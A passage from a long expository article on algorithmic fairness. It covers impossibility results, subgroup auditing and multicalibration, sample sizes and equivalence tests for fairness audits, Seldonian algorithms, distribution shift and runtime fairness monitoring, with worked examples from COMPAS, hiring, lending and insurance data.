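1. The groups differ, so δ is not zero and its length ‖δ‖ is positive.
2. The groups pass every criterion on the list, so δ is perpendicular to each of v₁ to vₘ.
3. Let v be δ/‖δ‖, the vector of length one that points the same way as δ. By step 2 it is perpendicular to everything on the list, and ⟨v, δ⟩ = ‖δ‖, which is positive.

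The missing criterion is thus the difference between the groups itself. Unlike the classical conflicts, this result does not need unequal base rates.

The theorem assumes that the groups differ, and a companion result shows that for every finite checklist, some pairs of differing groups pass it. Suppose the only criterion compares average test scores, and some people in the first group score 1, some 2 and some 3. If the second group is a copy of the first, except that 10% of its members move from 2 to 1 and another 10% from 2 to 3, the average stays the same but the distribution changes. In general, m criteria impose m equations on the shares of people at each score, and the requirement that the shares add up to 100% imposes one more. With m + 2 shares to adjust, there is always some change that satisfies all m + 1 equations, so the checklist doesn't detect it.

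Adding criteria still reduces what can go unnoticed. The best ones to add test the directions in which people's data vary most. After the best m criteria, the largest possible remaining difference is

> R × (λₘ₊₁)ʳ

where λₘ₊₁ is the variance of the data in the next direction, R limits the overall size of the difference, and a larger r means that less of it can lie in directions with little variance. If the variances fall in proportion to j^(−α), where j is a direction's rank, the remaining difference falls in proportion to m^(−αr). With α = 2 and r = 1/2, doubling the number of criteria halves the worst case, which never reaches zero.

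In real data, a fairly small number of criteria can account for most of the difference between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola found that the best 2 criteria accounted for all but about 10% of the squared difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. It took 12 criteria to do the same for women and men in a US income dataset, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in a Californian one. However, 10% of the squared difference is still about a third of the difference, and an auditor would not think of these criteria, which are directions computed from the data. When the researchers matched the groups to have exactly the same average for every input, a statistical test could still distinguish the groups in all three datasets.

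### Hiding group membership from the model

If the trouble starts with differences in the data, an institution might try to remove those differences. Fair representation learning trains a program to describe each person with new features that hide group membership but still help predict the outcome. Any model built on those features would automatically be fair.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, no features that help predict the outcome can guarantee that every classifier using them meets both demographic parity and equalized odds. The features would need the same distribution in the two groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome. But the groups contain different proportions of people with and without the outcome, so both conditions can hold only if the features carry no information about who has the outcome.

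Features that meet only one of the two demands can still be useful, and so can features that come close to meeting both. For a yes-or-no decision, the limit is

> selection-rate gap + error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR can be those of either group, and the error-rate gap is the larger of the gaps in those two rates. TPR − FPR measures how well the decision separates people with the outcome from people without it.

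In the earlier example with base rates of 50% and 30%, the tool with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups is exactly at this limit. Its only gap is the 8 points between its selection rates. To halve the gap, the institution could pick half of all people at random and leave them unflagged whatever the model recommends. The selection-rate gap then falls to 4 points, but the true positive rate falls to 35% and the false positive rate to 15%, which makes the tool half as good at telling people apart.

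COMPAS was far from the limit. With ProPublica's counts, the gaps had to total at least 3.5 percentage points, and they totaled 45 (24 in selection rates and 21 in false positive rates). On the COMPAS data, Matsui Smola and Smola constructed rules with equal error rates that separated people slightly better than COMPAS did. However, these rules use a different threshold for each race, and by Chouldechova's identity their flags would be less reliable for white defendants.

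### Whether every difference is unfair

The checklist theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, which many people would reject. Its proof does not involve the model, because δ compares the people in the groups. A court that released defendants by lottery would therefore fail the missing criterion too. In the COMPAS data that criterion was most closely related to age, and in the US income data to hours worked. Few people would call a risk tool unfair merely because one group of defendants is younger than the other. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

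The philosopher Brian Hedden has questioned whether several of the most common fairness criteria are necessary for fairness. A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute agrees that they are not necessary for every automated system, but argues that they may be for some of the most widely used systems.

Adding criteria can also do harm. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a college admissions example in which several popular criteria lead to a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than one chosen by a policy aimed directly at those goals. One criterion can be met only by admitting every applicant with the same probability.

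Whether the objection applies depends on what the institution wants to certify. For a yes-or-no tool, a finite checklist can certify every rate in the confusion table. The table has four cells, so the base rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate determine all its proportions, and two groups that match on those three rates match on all the others. The older obstacle remains, because base rates usually differ between groups.

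The theorem implies that equal selection rates at score thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 do not guarantee equal rates at 0.6, so an institution that moves its threshold needs a new test. Even if two groups match in base rates, score distribution and error rates at every cutoff, they can still differ in who receives the high scores. For example, the mistakes might be spread evenly in one group and fall mostly on older women in the other. A checklist based only on scores and outcomes cannot detect this difference, which is much harder to dismiss than a difference in age.

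### Limits on error ratios

Another set of proofs concerns a single measure, so conflicting criteria can't explain the results. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) divides the error rate in the rest of the population by the error rate in a subgroup, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The results also cover losses other than errors.

The first theorem assumes that some errors in the subgroup are unavoidable. If the lowest possible error rate there is e, and the ratio is r, then the overall error rate is at least r × e. When r is above 1, this bound is multiplied by one minus the subgroup's share of the population. Suppose a subgroup makes up 20% of the population and has an unavoidable error rate of 10%, while the rest could have 2%. The best rule has an overall error rate of 3.6%. Parity requires an overall rate of at least 10%, and the institution can only achieve it by making worse decisions about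 the other 80% of people, which doesn't help the subgroup.

Than overstates this by calling any decision rule "either bad or unfair". If both groups are equally hard to predict, the best rule already treats them equally. The theorem also sets no limit on false positive rates alone, because a tool that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero in every group.

A second theorem shows that if no model of the chosen type can predict well for a subgroup, parity again means worse predictions for everyone else, even with unlimited data. In this case, the institution may be able to fix the problem by using a more flexible model.

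The remaining theorem assumes that a perfect rule exists and that a program must learn it from n examples. To prove this, Than divides the population outside the subgroup into at least 2n cells and chooses the correct answer for each by coin flip. The examples cover at most half of the cells, and the program can only guess in the rest. Its average error rate outside the subgroup is therefore at least 1/4, and since no error rate exceeds 1, the ratio also averages at least 1/4.

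But parity is a ratio of 1, so a lower bound of 1/4 does not rule it out. The proof does show that no learning method can guarantee low error without assumptions about the population. Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially many examples. The argument replaces the subgroup's error rate with a floor c whenever the rate is below c, and uses a bound on worst-case overall error that is proportional to c. However, the bound applies to every learning method, fair or not, and to every c up to 1. With c = 1, it rules out low worst-case error for any number of examples, so it does not show that fairness itself requires more examples.

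### Passing by race and by sex

The other way to extend a checklist is to test more groups. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 100 in each combination of race and sex, and a rule selects all the Black men, all the white women and nobody else:

| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
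| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The selection rate is 50% for Black and white applicants and 50% for men and women. An auditor who tests race and sex separately would report two impact ratios of 1. Yet every combination of race and sex has a selection rate of either 0% or 100%, and no Black women are selected. Testing each attribute separately for equalized odds and predictive parity would not reveal this disparity either. If half the people in each combination are qualified, the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value are all 50% for both races and both sexes.

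Less extreme rules can pass in the same way. If the rule selected 60% of Black men and white women and 40% of Black women and white men, the impact ratios for race and sex would still be 1. But across the four combinations, the lowest ratio would be 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to define fairness gerrymandering, in which a model looks fair for each group on a list but not for subgroups that cut across them. This can happen without anyone intending it. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that models repaired with common fairness methods often pass tests on single attributes but still show substantial disparities for combinations of them. Operating records from Barcelona also show intersectional gaps.

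### The cost of searching subgroups

An auditor can test every combination of two attributes, but ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million. A guarantee also cannot cover every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to subgroups that a simple rule can describe, such as a combination of attributes or a weighted sum of them above some cutoff.

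They also weight each disparity by the size of the subgroup. For selection rates, the test is

> subgroup's share of the population × gap from the overall selection rate ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. In the table above, each cell holds a quarter of the applicants and is 50 points from the overall rate, which gives 0.125. The weighting makes it possible to estimate a very large number of disparities from a moderate sample, although the precision available for any one small group is a separate statistical problem. It also weakens the guarantee. A tolerance of 0.005 allows a gap of only 1 point for half the population, but a gap of 50 points for a subgroup of 1%.

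Finding the worst subgroup is mainly a computing problem. Kearns and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a familiar machine learning task, in which the auditor tries to predict the model's decisions from people's protected attributes. If a simple rule predicts them clearly better than always guessing the same decision, the people who fit the rule, or those who do not, form a subgroup that the model treats differently. In the example, the rule "Black man or white woman" predicts every decision.

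Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always complete this task in a reasonable time, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Auditors can still search with ordinary learning methods, which often do well at such tasks in practice. If a search identifies a subgroup, anyone can check how that subgroup is treated, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one, so it provides weaker support for a guarantee.

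Kearns and colleagues also turned the search into a way of training models. One program, the learner, fits a model to predict accurately, and another, the auditor, searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap in false positive rates. The learner then fits a new model with a penalty for that gap, and the process repeats for thousands of rounds. They tested this on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime and using 18 protected attributes, mostly about race. At one extreme, the model misclassified about 12% of communities and had a weighted gap of 0.025. At the other, the auditor found no gap, but the error rate was about 21%, compared with 30% for predicting low crime everywhere. These figures were measured on the training records, and the auditor used a fast method that could miss subgroups.

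### Calibration for many groups at once

A score can be calibrated for a group and still be unfair to people within it. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from a poor community, 100 of whom have steady jobs. Of these 100, 80% would repay a loan, compared with 5% of the other 400. Overall, 20% would repay, so a score of 0.2 for all 500 is calibrated for the community. But a lender that rejects applicants with that score turns away 80 people with steady jobs who would have repaid.

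To prevent this, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated, within a tolerance α, for every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap, and they can be any that a chosen type of simple computation can pick out from the data, as long as each contains at least a share γ of the population. Applicants with steady jobs are such a group, so the lender would have to score them at about 0.8.

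Their algorithm starts with any score and looks for a group in which people with the same score have the outcome noticeably more or less often than the score implies. It corrects those people's scores and repeats the search until it finds no such group. Each correction makes the scores more accurate overall, so the process has to end.

The number of examples that suffices grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million roughly doubles it. Tightening the tolerance or including smaller groups increases it much faster. In the formula that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, halving the tolerance multiplies this number by about 45, and reducing the minimum group size from 10% to 1% multiplies it by about 32. Computing time generally grows with the number of groups, and in the worst case the search is as hard as the one Kearns and colleagues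 studied.

Making an existing model multicalibrated barely reduces its accuracy, raising its mean squared error by less than 6α. This is a much smaller loss than most fairness criteria cause, because a calibrated score has to be right on average about each group, which an accurate score should be anyway.

Multicalibration does not guarantee equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with ten days of forecasts for two cities. In one city, the forecast is an 80% chance of rain every day, and it rains on eight days. In the other, the forecast is 20% every day, and it rains on two. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the dry days in the first city had a much higher predicted chance of rain than those in the second. The researchers see no discrimination in this, because nobody could have identified the dry days in advance. They make a similar point about Tay-Sachs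 disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. An accurate test may have a higher false positive rate for that population, and lowering its members' predicted risk would not serve them. The argument is weaker for a welfare investigation, where a false positive burdens an innocent person.

The guarantee also depends on the recorded outcomes. If a lender's records reflect past discrimination, a multicalibrated score will reproduce that discrimination accurately for every group. The guarantee covers only groups that are large enough and identifiable from the data. If the lender's records omit employment, for example, no method can identify the applicants with steady jobs.

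The smallest possible group is a single individual. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that meeting group criteria does not guarantee fair treatment of individuals, and that the two aims can conflict. To equalise selection rates, an institution may have to accept one applicant and reject another with nearly the same qualifications because they belong to different groups.

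## Statistics: what a finite test can certify

The proofs in the previous sections treat a system's error rates as known. An auditor has to estimate them from a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different numbers. Any claim based on that sample therefore has a margin of error, which for small groups is often wider than the gap in error rates the auditor wants to rule out.

### How many people a comparison needs

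Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of the people in one group who don't have the outcome it predicts, and 12% in another. If an auditor tests 500 such people from each group, chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about 2 percentage points in either direction, which is as large as the gap itself. This typical movement, called the standard error, falls to about 0.7 points with 3,840 people from each group.

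The figure of 3,840 comes from two conventions. A significance level of 5% means that when two groups have equal rates, the test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. To achieve this, the test reports a difference only when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Power of 80% means that the test detects a real gap of the stated size four times out of five, which requires the true gap to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The 2-point gap therefore has to equal about 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives

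> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,840

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula, with versions for other rates.

Because this test compares false positive rates, the 3,840 people in each group must all be people without the outcome. If a fifth of a group has the outcome, the auditor needs 4,800 members of that group. If the group makes up 5% of applicants, that takes 96,000 applicants. Comparing missed cases takes more applicants, because fewer people have the outcome. If the system misses 10% of true cases in one group and 12% in the other, the auditor needs 3,840 people with the outcome from each group, which takes 384,000 applicants. Smaller gaps also require larger samples. Telling a false positive rate of 10% from one of 11% takes about 14,700 people without the outcome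 per group.

An auditor who can choose whom to test can test fewer people in total by drawing a larger share of them from the small group. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient split depends on how variable the measure is in each group, which in this example means nearly equal numbers from both. An auditor working from operating records can't choose the split, because people appear in the records in whatever proportions they apply. Missing demographic records, a problem in New York City's hiring audits, reduce the usable sample further.

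Some groups are so small that a system could refuse every member without producing statistically significant evidence of discrimination. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that if a system refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members for a test to find that the system disadvantages it, even if it refuses all of them. The probability of 34 refusals in a row by luck is 0.9³⁴, or 2.8%, and a two-sided test at the 5% level allows only 2.5% in each direction.

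Ferrara and colleagues also compared their test with a fixed threshold of 10 points. They trained models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group defined by several attributes, the fixed threshold flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result in all of them. In a US income dataset, the fixed threshold failed to flag a large group's gap, even though the gap was too consistent to be due to chance.

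Checking many groups increases the required sample size further. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair system has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual correction is to divide the 5% among the tests, which raises the required sample size from 3,840 to about 7,300. Subgroup audits therefore need more people per group, although narrower groups contain fewer people.

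### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

To check the earlier guarantee that a hiring tool's true positive rates for women and men differ by no more than 3 percentage points, an auditor tests the tool on 200 qualified men and 200 qualified women. It shortlists 70% of the men and 64% of the women. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the difference is not statistically significant, and the vendor could truthfully say so. But the same data are compatible with a true gap of 13 points, and the vendor could have made a significant result even less likely by testing fewer people.

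Very large samples create the opposite problem. With 50,000 qualified people per group, a one-point difference would be highly statistically significant, even though it is well within the tolerance.

Equivalence testing avoids both problems by starting from the assumption that the gap is too large and requiring the data to refute it. The standard procedure, which Schuirmann introduced for drug regulation in 1987, has three steps:

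1. Before looking at the data, choose the tolerance, here 3 points.
2. Test at the 5% level whether the data rule out a gap of 3 points or more in favour of men, and separately whether they rule out one of 3 points or more in favour of women.
3. Declare the rates equivalent only if the data rule out both.

The two 5% risks do not add up to 10%, because the true gap cannot favour men and women at the same time. According to *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), the data pass both tests exactly when a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the tolerance. The paper recommends publishing the interval with the tolerance, so that readers can see how a different tolerance would change the verdict.

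Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, add a third verdict for cases in which the interval crosses the limit. Here are three invented audits of the hiring tool under their rule:

| Qualified people tested per group | Share shortlisted, men and women | Significant difference from zero? | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Verdict at a tolerance of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
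| 200 | 70% and 64% | No | −1.7 to 13.7 | Insufficient information |
| 3,000 | 70% and 62% | Yes | 6.0 to 10.0 | Fail |
| 50,000 | 70% and 69% | Yes | 0.5 to 1.5 | Pass |

A significance test would clear only the first tool, which has the weakest evidence of fairness, and would flag the only one that passes.

If the tool shortlists about 70% of qualified people and has no true gap between groups, an auditor needs about 4,000 qualified people per group for an 80% chance of passing it. That number rises to 6,500 if the true gap is one percentage point and to 26,000 if it is two. An institution that wants to prove compliance with a small sample therefore needs a system whose true gap is well below the limit.

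The choice of test also determines who bears the burden of proof. Huang and Hooker think the firm should bear it, since the firm controls the system. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) distinguish two other aims an auditor may have: certifying a violation, which requires protection against false accusations, and screening for early warnings, which requires protection against missed violations. Each aim needs its own test. Because the same dataset can fail to prove either a violation or compliance, readers need to know which one the audit was designed to prove, as the disputed significance result for a police facial recognition system illustrates.

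Huang and Hooker applied equivalence testing to car insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 Illinois insurers for the same hypothetical driver across 923 zip codes. After they adjusted for local risk and for location in Chicago, every insurer charged more in zip codes where most residents were not white, by $34 to $158 a year. All 34 failed the test, which required both a price ratio within the four-fifths limit and a gap below 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. The result depended on the choice of tolerance, since USAA Casualty's quotes were 9.5% higher in the minority zip codes and would have passed on the ratio alone. The figures are averages for neighbourhoods, adjusted with risk data several years older than the quotes, so part of the gap may reflect risk that the adjustment missed.

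An audit can also go wrong by miscalculating the uncertainty in its estimates. Huang and Hooker tested whether a measure of local risk was acting as a stand-in for race by checking how much its estimated effect on price changed once they included the racial composition of the zip code. The standard formula overstates the uncertainty in this change because it treats the two estimates as independent, even though they come from the same prices. None of the 34 changes was statistically significant under that formula, but all were under their corrected one, and 16 also exceeded the 10% threshold they had set for concern.

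### A bound that assumes less

The sample sizes so far rely on an approximation, the bell curve, and on a guess about the rates. Hoeffding's inequality needs neither. For n people drawn independently,

> chance that a measured rate is off by more than ε ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

Suppose an auditor wants to know the false positive rate in each of two groups to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence that both figures are right. The auditor splits the 5% risk of error equally between the two rates and sets the formula equal to 0.025 with ε = 0.01. This gives n = ln(80)/0.0002, or about 21,900 people without the outcome in each group. Finding that many in the group that makes up 5% of applicants takes about 550,000 applicants. Even then, the auditor knows the gap between the rates only to within two percentage points.

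For rates of 10% to 12%, the bell-curve approximation would require about 4,500 to 5,300 people per group for the same precision. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it holds for every possible rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest, and because it holds exactly at any sample size. It is the safer choice for a formal guarantee, but it requires a much larger sample than an auditor with a reasonable idea of the rates would otherwise need.

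Statisticians call such bounds distribution-free because they make no assumption about the rates. They do assume that the sample comes from the population in the claim, so the guarantee doesn't cover next year's applicants if they differ from that population.

### Algorithms that return a model only if it passes

A developer can also build the test into training. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed "Seldonian" algorithms, which return a model only when the data show, with high confidence, that it meets a limit set by the user.

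The user provides a measure of unfairness, g, for which zero or less is acceptable, and a maximum risk, δ. For a limit of 3 points on the gap in true positive rates, g is the size of the gap minus 3 points. In the basic version, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. It divides the data into two parts, with 20% in the first and 80% in the second.
2. Using only the first part, it looks for the most accurate model that it predicts will pass the test in the next step. This is the candidate.
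3. Using only the second part, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g, which is a figure that the true g exceeds with probability at most δ.
4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The result is a guarantee about the algorithm:

> Pr(g(returned model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where "No Solution Found" counts as fair. The split is essential, because a model chosen for looking fair on some data will tend to look fairer on those data than it is. For the same reason, a developer who gets no solution and keeps adjusting the settings until a model passes on the same test data no longer has the guarantee.

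The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns an unfair model, which is weaker than limiting how often a returned model is unfair. If δ is 5% and the algorithm finds a solution in only one run out of ten, half of the models it returns could be unfair without breaking the guarantee.

Thomas and colleagues calculate the bound in step 3 with either Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t-test, which relies on a normal approximation. They call the t-test versions quasi-Seldonian because the approximation is not exact. Their main example, which predicts students' grades on a scale up to 4, shows why someone might accept it. The average prediction errors for men and women could differ by at most 0.05 grade points. Suppose the safety test has 15,000 pairs of one man and one woman. Within each pair, the difference between the prediction errors can range from −8 to 8, so Hoeffding's inequality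 adds about 0.18 to the measured gap, and the algorithm would reject even a model with no measured gap. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the t-test adds only about 0.016.

The grades came from 43,303 students in Brazil, and the models predicted them from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods, including a neural network, overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference within the limit. In a second experiment, the researchers predicted whether a student's average would be above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness and with δ set to 5%. Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five, with little loss of accuracy. Two other methods designed for fairness each violated at least one definition.

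Letting the algorithm return no solution is also useful when a user sets limits that cannot all be met. If two limits conflict, as the criteria in the proofs do when base rates differ, the algorithm should, with high probability, return no solution. It can also return none because it has too little data, and the user cannot tell from the output which reason applies.

Later work extends the method. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) applies it to learned features, aiming to keep the selection-rate gap of any model built on them below a chosen limit. This aim is compatible with the earlier impossibility result because it concerns only demographic parity. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) defines fairness by a decision's later effect on people, such as whether a loan left the borrower better off.

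All of these guarantees assume that the people the model is used on come from the same distribution as the test data. A certificate from any method covers only the version of the system that the auditor examined.

### What fails when the population changes

A gap can appear even though the model treats every kind of applicant exactly as before. In this invented example, a tool's selection rates depend on both race and sex:

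| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 40% |
| Men | 50% | 40% |
| All, if half of each racial group are women | 40% | 40% |
| All, if 80% of each racial group are women | 34% | 40% |

An auditor with a balanced sample would find perfect demographic parity by race. If the employer then advertises mostly to women, a 6-point gap appears.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, designed a Seldonian algorithm called Shifty for this situation. If the developer knows the new share of women, Shifty weights each person in the test data by the new share of that person's sex divided by the old share. In the example, women have a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and men 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the weighted data show the 6-point gap before it occurs. If the developer knows only a range for the share of women, Shifty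 calculates the upper bound for the worst composition in that range and returns a model only if it passes for that composition. Weighting makes the estimates less precise. In the example, 1,000 people provide about as much information as 735 would without weights.

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* tested Shifty on US census records, defining fairness by race and simulating a change in the share of each sex. Ordinary Seldonian models were fair on the original population but often became unfair after the change, while Shifty's failure rate stayed below the 5% limit. Shifty needed slightly more data, and under some fairness constraints it often found no solution.

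Shifty assumes that only the demographic shares change, and that the mix of qualifications, outcomes and race within each sex stays the same. The experiment does not test this assumption, because the researchers created the change by resampling the same records in a way that satisfied it. A new advertising campaign could easily attract women with different qualifications, and then the guarantee might not hold.

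Another kind of shift leaves some criteria intact. Suppose that two groups both have a base rate of 30%, and a model has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in each. It selects 42% of each group, and half of the people it selects have the outcome. If one group's base rate then rises to 50%, while people with and without the outcome look the same as before, the error rates do not change and equalized odds still holds. But the model now selects 50% of that group, and 70% of those selected have the outcome, so demographic parity and predictive parity both fail. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves in general which criteria carry over under this type of shift and which can drift with no change to the model. An institution that expects base rates to change therefore has a practical reason to choose a guarantee about error rates.

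Other certificates cover a range of possible future populations. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define a fair model as one whose predictions stay stable when the mix of groups changes. Under demographic parity, the model selects each group at the same rate, so the overall selection rate does not depend on the mix. If the model instead selects 40% of one group and 16% of another, each 10-point increase in the first group's share of the population raises the overall rate by 2.4 points. Their guarantees hold across a range of mixes, so a developer does not have to know the actual one.

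*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) defines a distance between populations and calculates the worst unfairness over every population within a chosen distance of the test data. This covers any kind of shift up to that limit, including shifts nobody thought to describe, but somebody has to choose the distance. If it is too small, the real change may fall outside it, and if it is too large, few useful models will pass.

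The hardest case is a change in how people's characteristics relate to their outcomes. For example, a new benefit rule might make a certain type of claim faulty much more often, even though the claims look the same as last year's. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured the effect of such changes on systems that answer only when they are confident enough. The experiments were not about fairness, but the difficulty is the same. When only the mix of requests changed, reweighting restored the system's reliability, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the relationship changed, the inputs contained no sign of it. Recalibrating with new outcome data helped after a moderate change, but again eliminated about half of the answers. After a larger change, the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether.

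### Monitoring a system in use

A fairness certificate issued before use depends on assumptions about the future. An institution can instead keep measuring fairness as the system operates. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) describe this in *Algorithmic Fairness* as treating fairness as a runtime property.

Repeating an ordinary test does not work because the risk of a false alarm accumulates. If an agency tests a fair system on new data every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. The risk also exceeds 5% and keeps growing if the agency tests all the accumulated data each month.

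*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) uses tests that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results. In a simple version, the auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and looks at people in pairs, one from group A and one from group B. Before seeing each pair's results, the auditor bets half of the money that the system flags only the person from group A. The money grows by half if that happens, falls by half if the system flags only the person from group B, and otherwise stays the same.

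If the system flags both groups at the same rate, these bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the total after every pair, stop as soon as it reaches $20, and report a disparity with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Large disparities show up quickly. At the invented welfare model's selection rates of 40% and 16%, the money would typically reach $20 after about 45 pairs. At rates of 12% and 10%, it would take about 2,900 pairs even with the best possible stake, which the auditor would not know in advance. Continuous checking lets the auditor start without fixing a sample size, but detecting small gaps still requires thousands of people.

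*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) applies a similar idea to outside audits. The auditor sends test cases to a fixed model and stops once there is enough evidence to decide whether the gap is within the tolerance. It can also use the model's confidence scores where the institution provides them. This reduces the number of queries, but the result still depends on whether the test cases resemble the people the model is used on.

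A monitor can also report a running estimate of the gap. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update the estimate and its margin of error after each decision. The confidence level applies to any single moment chosen in advance if the margin is pointwise, and to all moments together if it is uniform. An official who wants to check the figures at any time and act on the worst one needs the uniform margin, which is wider.

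These monitors assume that the system's underlying behaviour does not change. If a system is fair for eleven months and then has a 12-point gap in December, the average gap for the year is only one point. Using only recent decisions makes the change visible but leaves a smaller sample. If a group provides 320 people without the outcome each month, it takes a year to reach the 3,840 needed to detect a 2-point gap. Cano and colleagues conclude that the right monitoring method depends on how fast conditions change, how far ahead the claim extends and how much confidence it requires. They also distinguish the fairness of past decisions, which can be calculated directly, from the fairness of the system's underlying tendencies, which a monitor can only estimate.

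Software for monitoring fairness is still new. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) report that existing tools have critical shortcomings for high-stakes decisions. Their own tool lets an operator write a criterion as a conditional probability, such as the chance that a sound claim from group A is flagged, and tracks it as decisions come in.

Monitoring does not protect the people affected before it raises an alarm. In the *Available Guardrails* experiments, monitoring detected a 2.5% change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

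### Late and missing outcomes

Monitoring error rates requires true outcomes, which may arrive late. If a tool predicts rearrest within two years, nobody can confirm that a defendant it scored in January 2027 was a false positive until January 2029. Using the outcomes known earlier would be misleading, because a rearrest is known when it happens, while the absence of one is certain only at the end of the two years. After six months, everyone with a known outcome has been rearrested. The monitor has to wait until the full period has passed for everyone scored in a given month, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model, or switch to a shorter period, which measures a different outcome.

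Other outcomes are never observed. Suppose the welfare agency in the opening example investigates only flagged claims. In group A, it would find that 300 of the 400 flagged claims were faulty and 100 were sound, but it would not learn which of the other 600 were faulty. If all 600 were faulty, the false positive rate would be 100%, and if all were sound, it would be 100/700, or 14%. In group B, the range would be 5% to 100%. The agency therefore cannot tell from its records which group has the higher false positive rate. More data of the same kind would let it estimate the ends of each range more precisely but would not narrow the range.

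A small random check of unflagged claims greatly reduces the uncertainty. Suppose the agency investigates 100 of them in each group and finds 33 faulty in group A and 10 in group B. The 95% range for the false positive rate shrinks to roughly 18% to 22% in group A and 4.7% to 5.4% in group B, so the rates clearly differ. The true positive rates remain uncertain, at about 54% to 68% in group A and 47% to 78% in group B, which is consistent with equal rates or a large gap in either direction. To certify equal true positive rates, the agency would have to investigate many more people whom the model gave it no reason to suspect.

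The check has to be random. If caseworkers choose which unflagged claims to investigate, they will probably pick suspicious ones, and the estimates will overstate how much the model missed. Singh and colleagues similarly warn that people who respond to an audit may differ from those who do not.

In other settings a random check is much more expensive, or harmful. An employer can learn how rejected applicants would have performed only by hiring some of them. To learn whether detained defendants would have reoffended, a court would have to release some it considers dangerous.

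## Controlled experiments on fairness tests and repairs

The statistical tests in the previous section depend on the recorded outcomes being correct, but in hiring those outcomes are often the past decisions of recruiters, who may have discriminated. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they control the data and know what equal treatment would look like.

### How biased labels hide a disparity

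In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) studied biased labels using an earlier field experiment on age discrimination, in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The younger and older applicants had comparable skills, so equal treatment would have produced roughly equal callback rates.

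Sariola and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a neural network to predict callbacks. Each model shortlisted the top 16% of applicants, the same share that employers had called back. The main measure was the false positive rate, here the share of applicants without a callback whom the model shortlisted. A false positive helps an applicant, so a higher rate for younger people means the model favours them.

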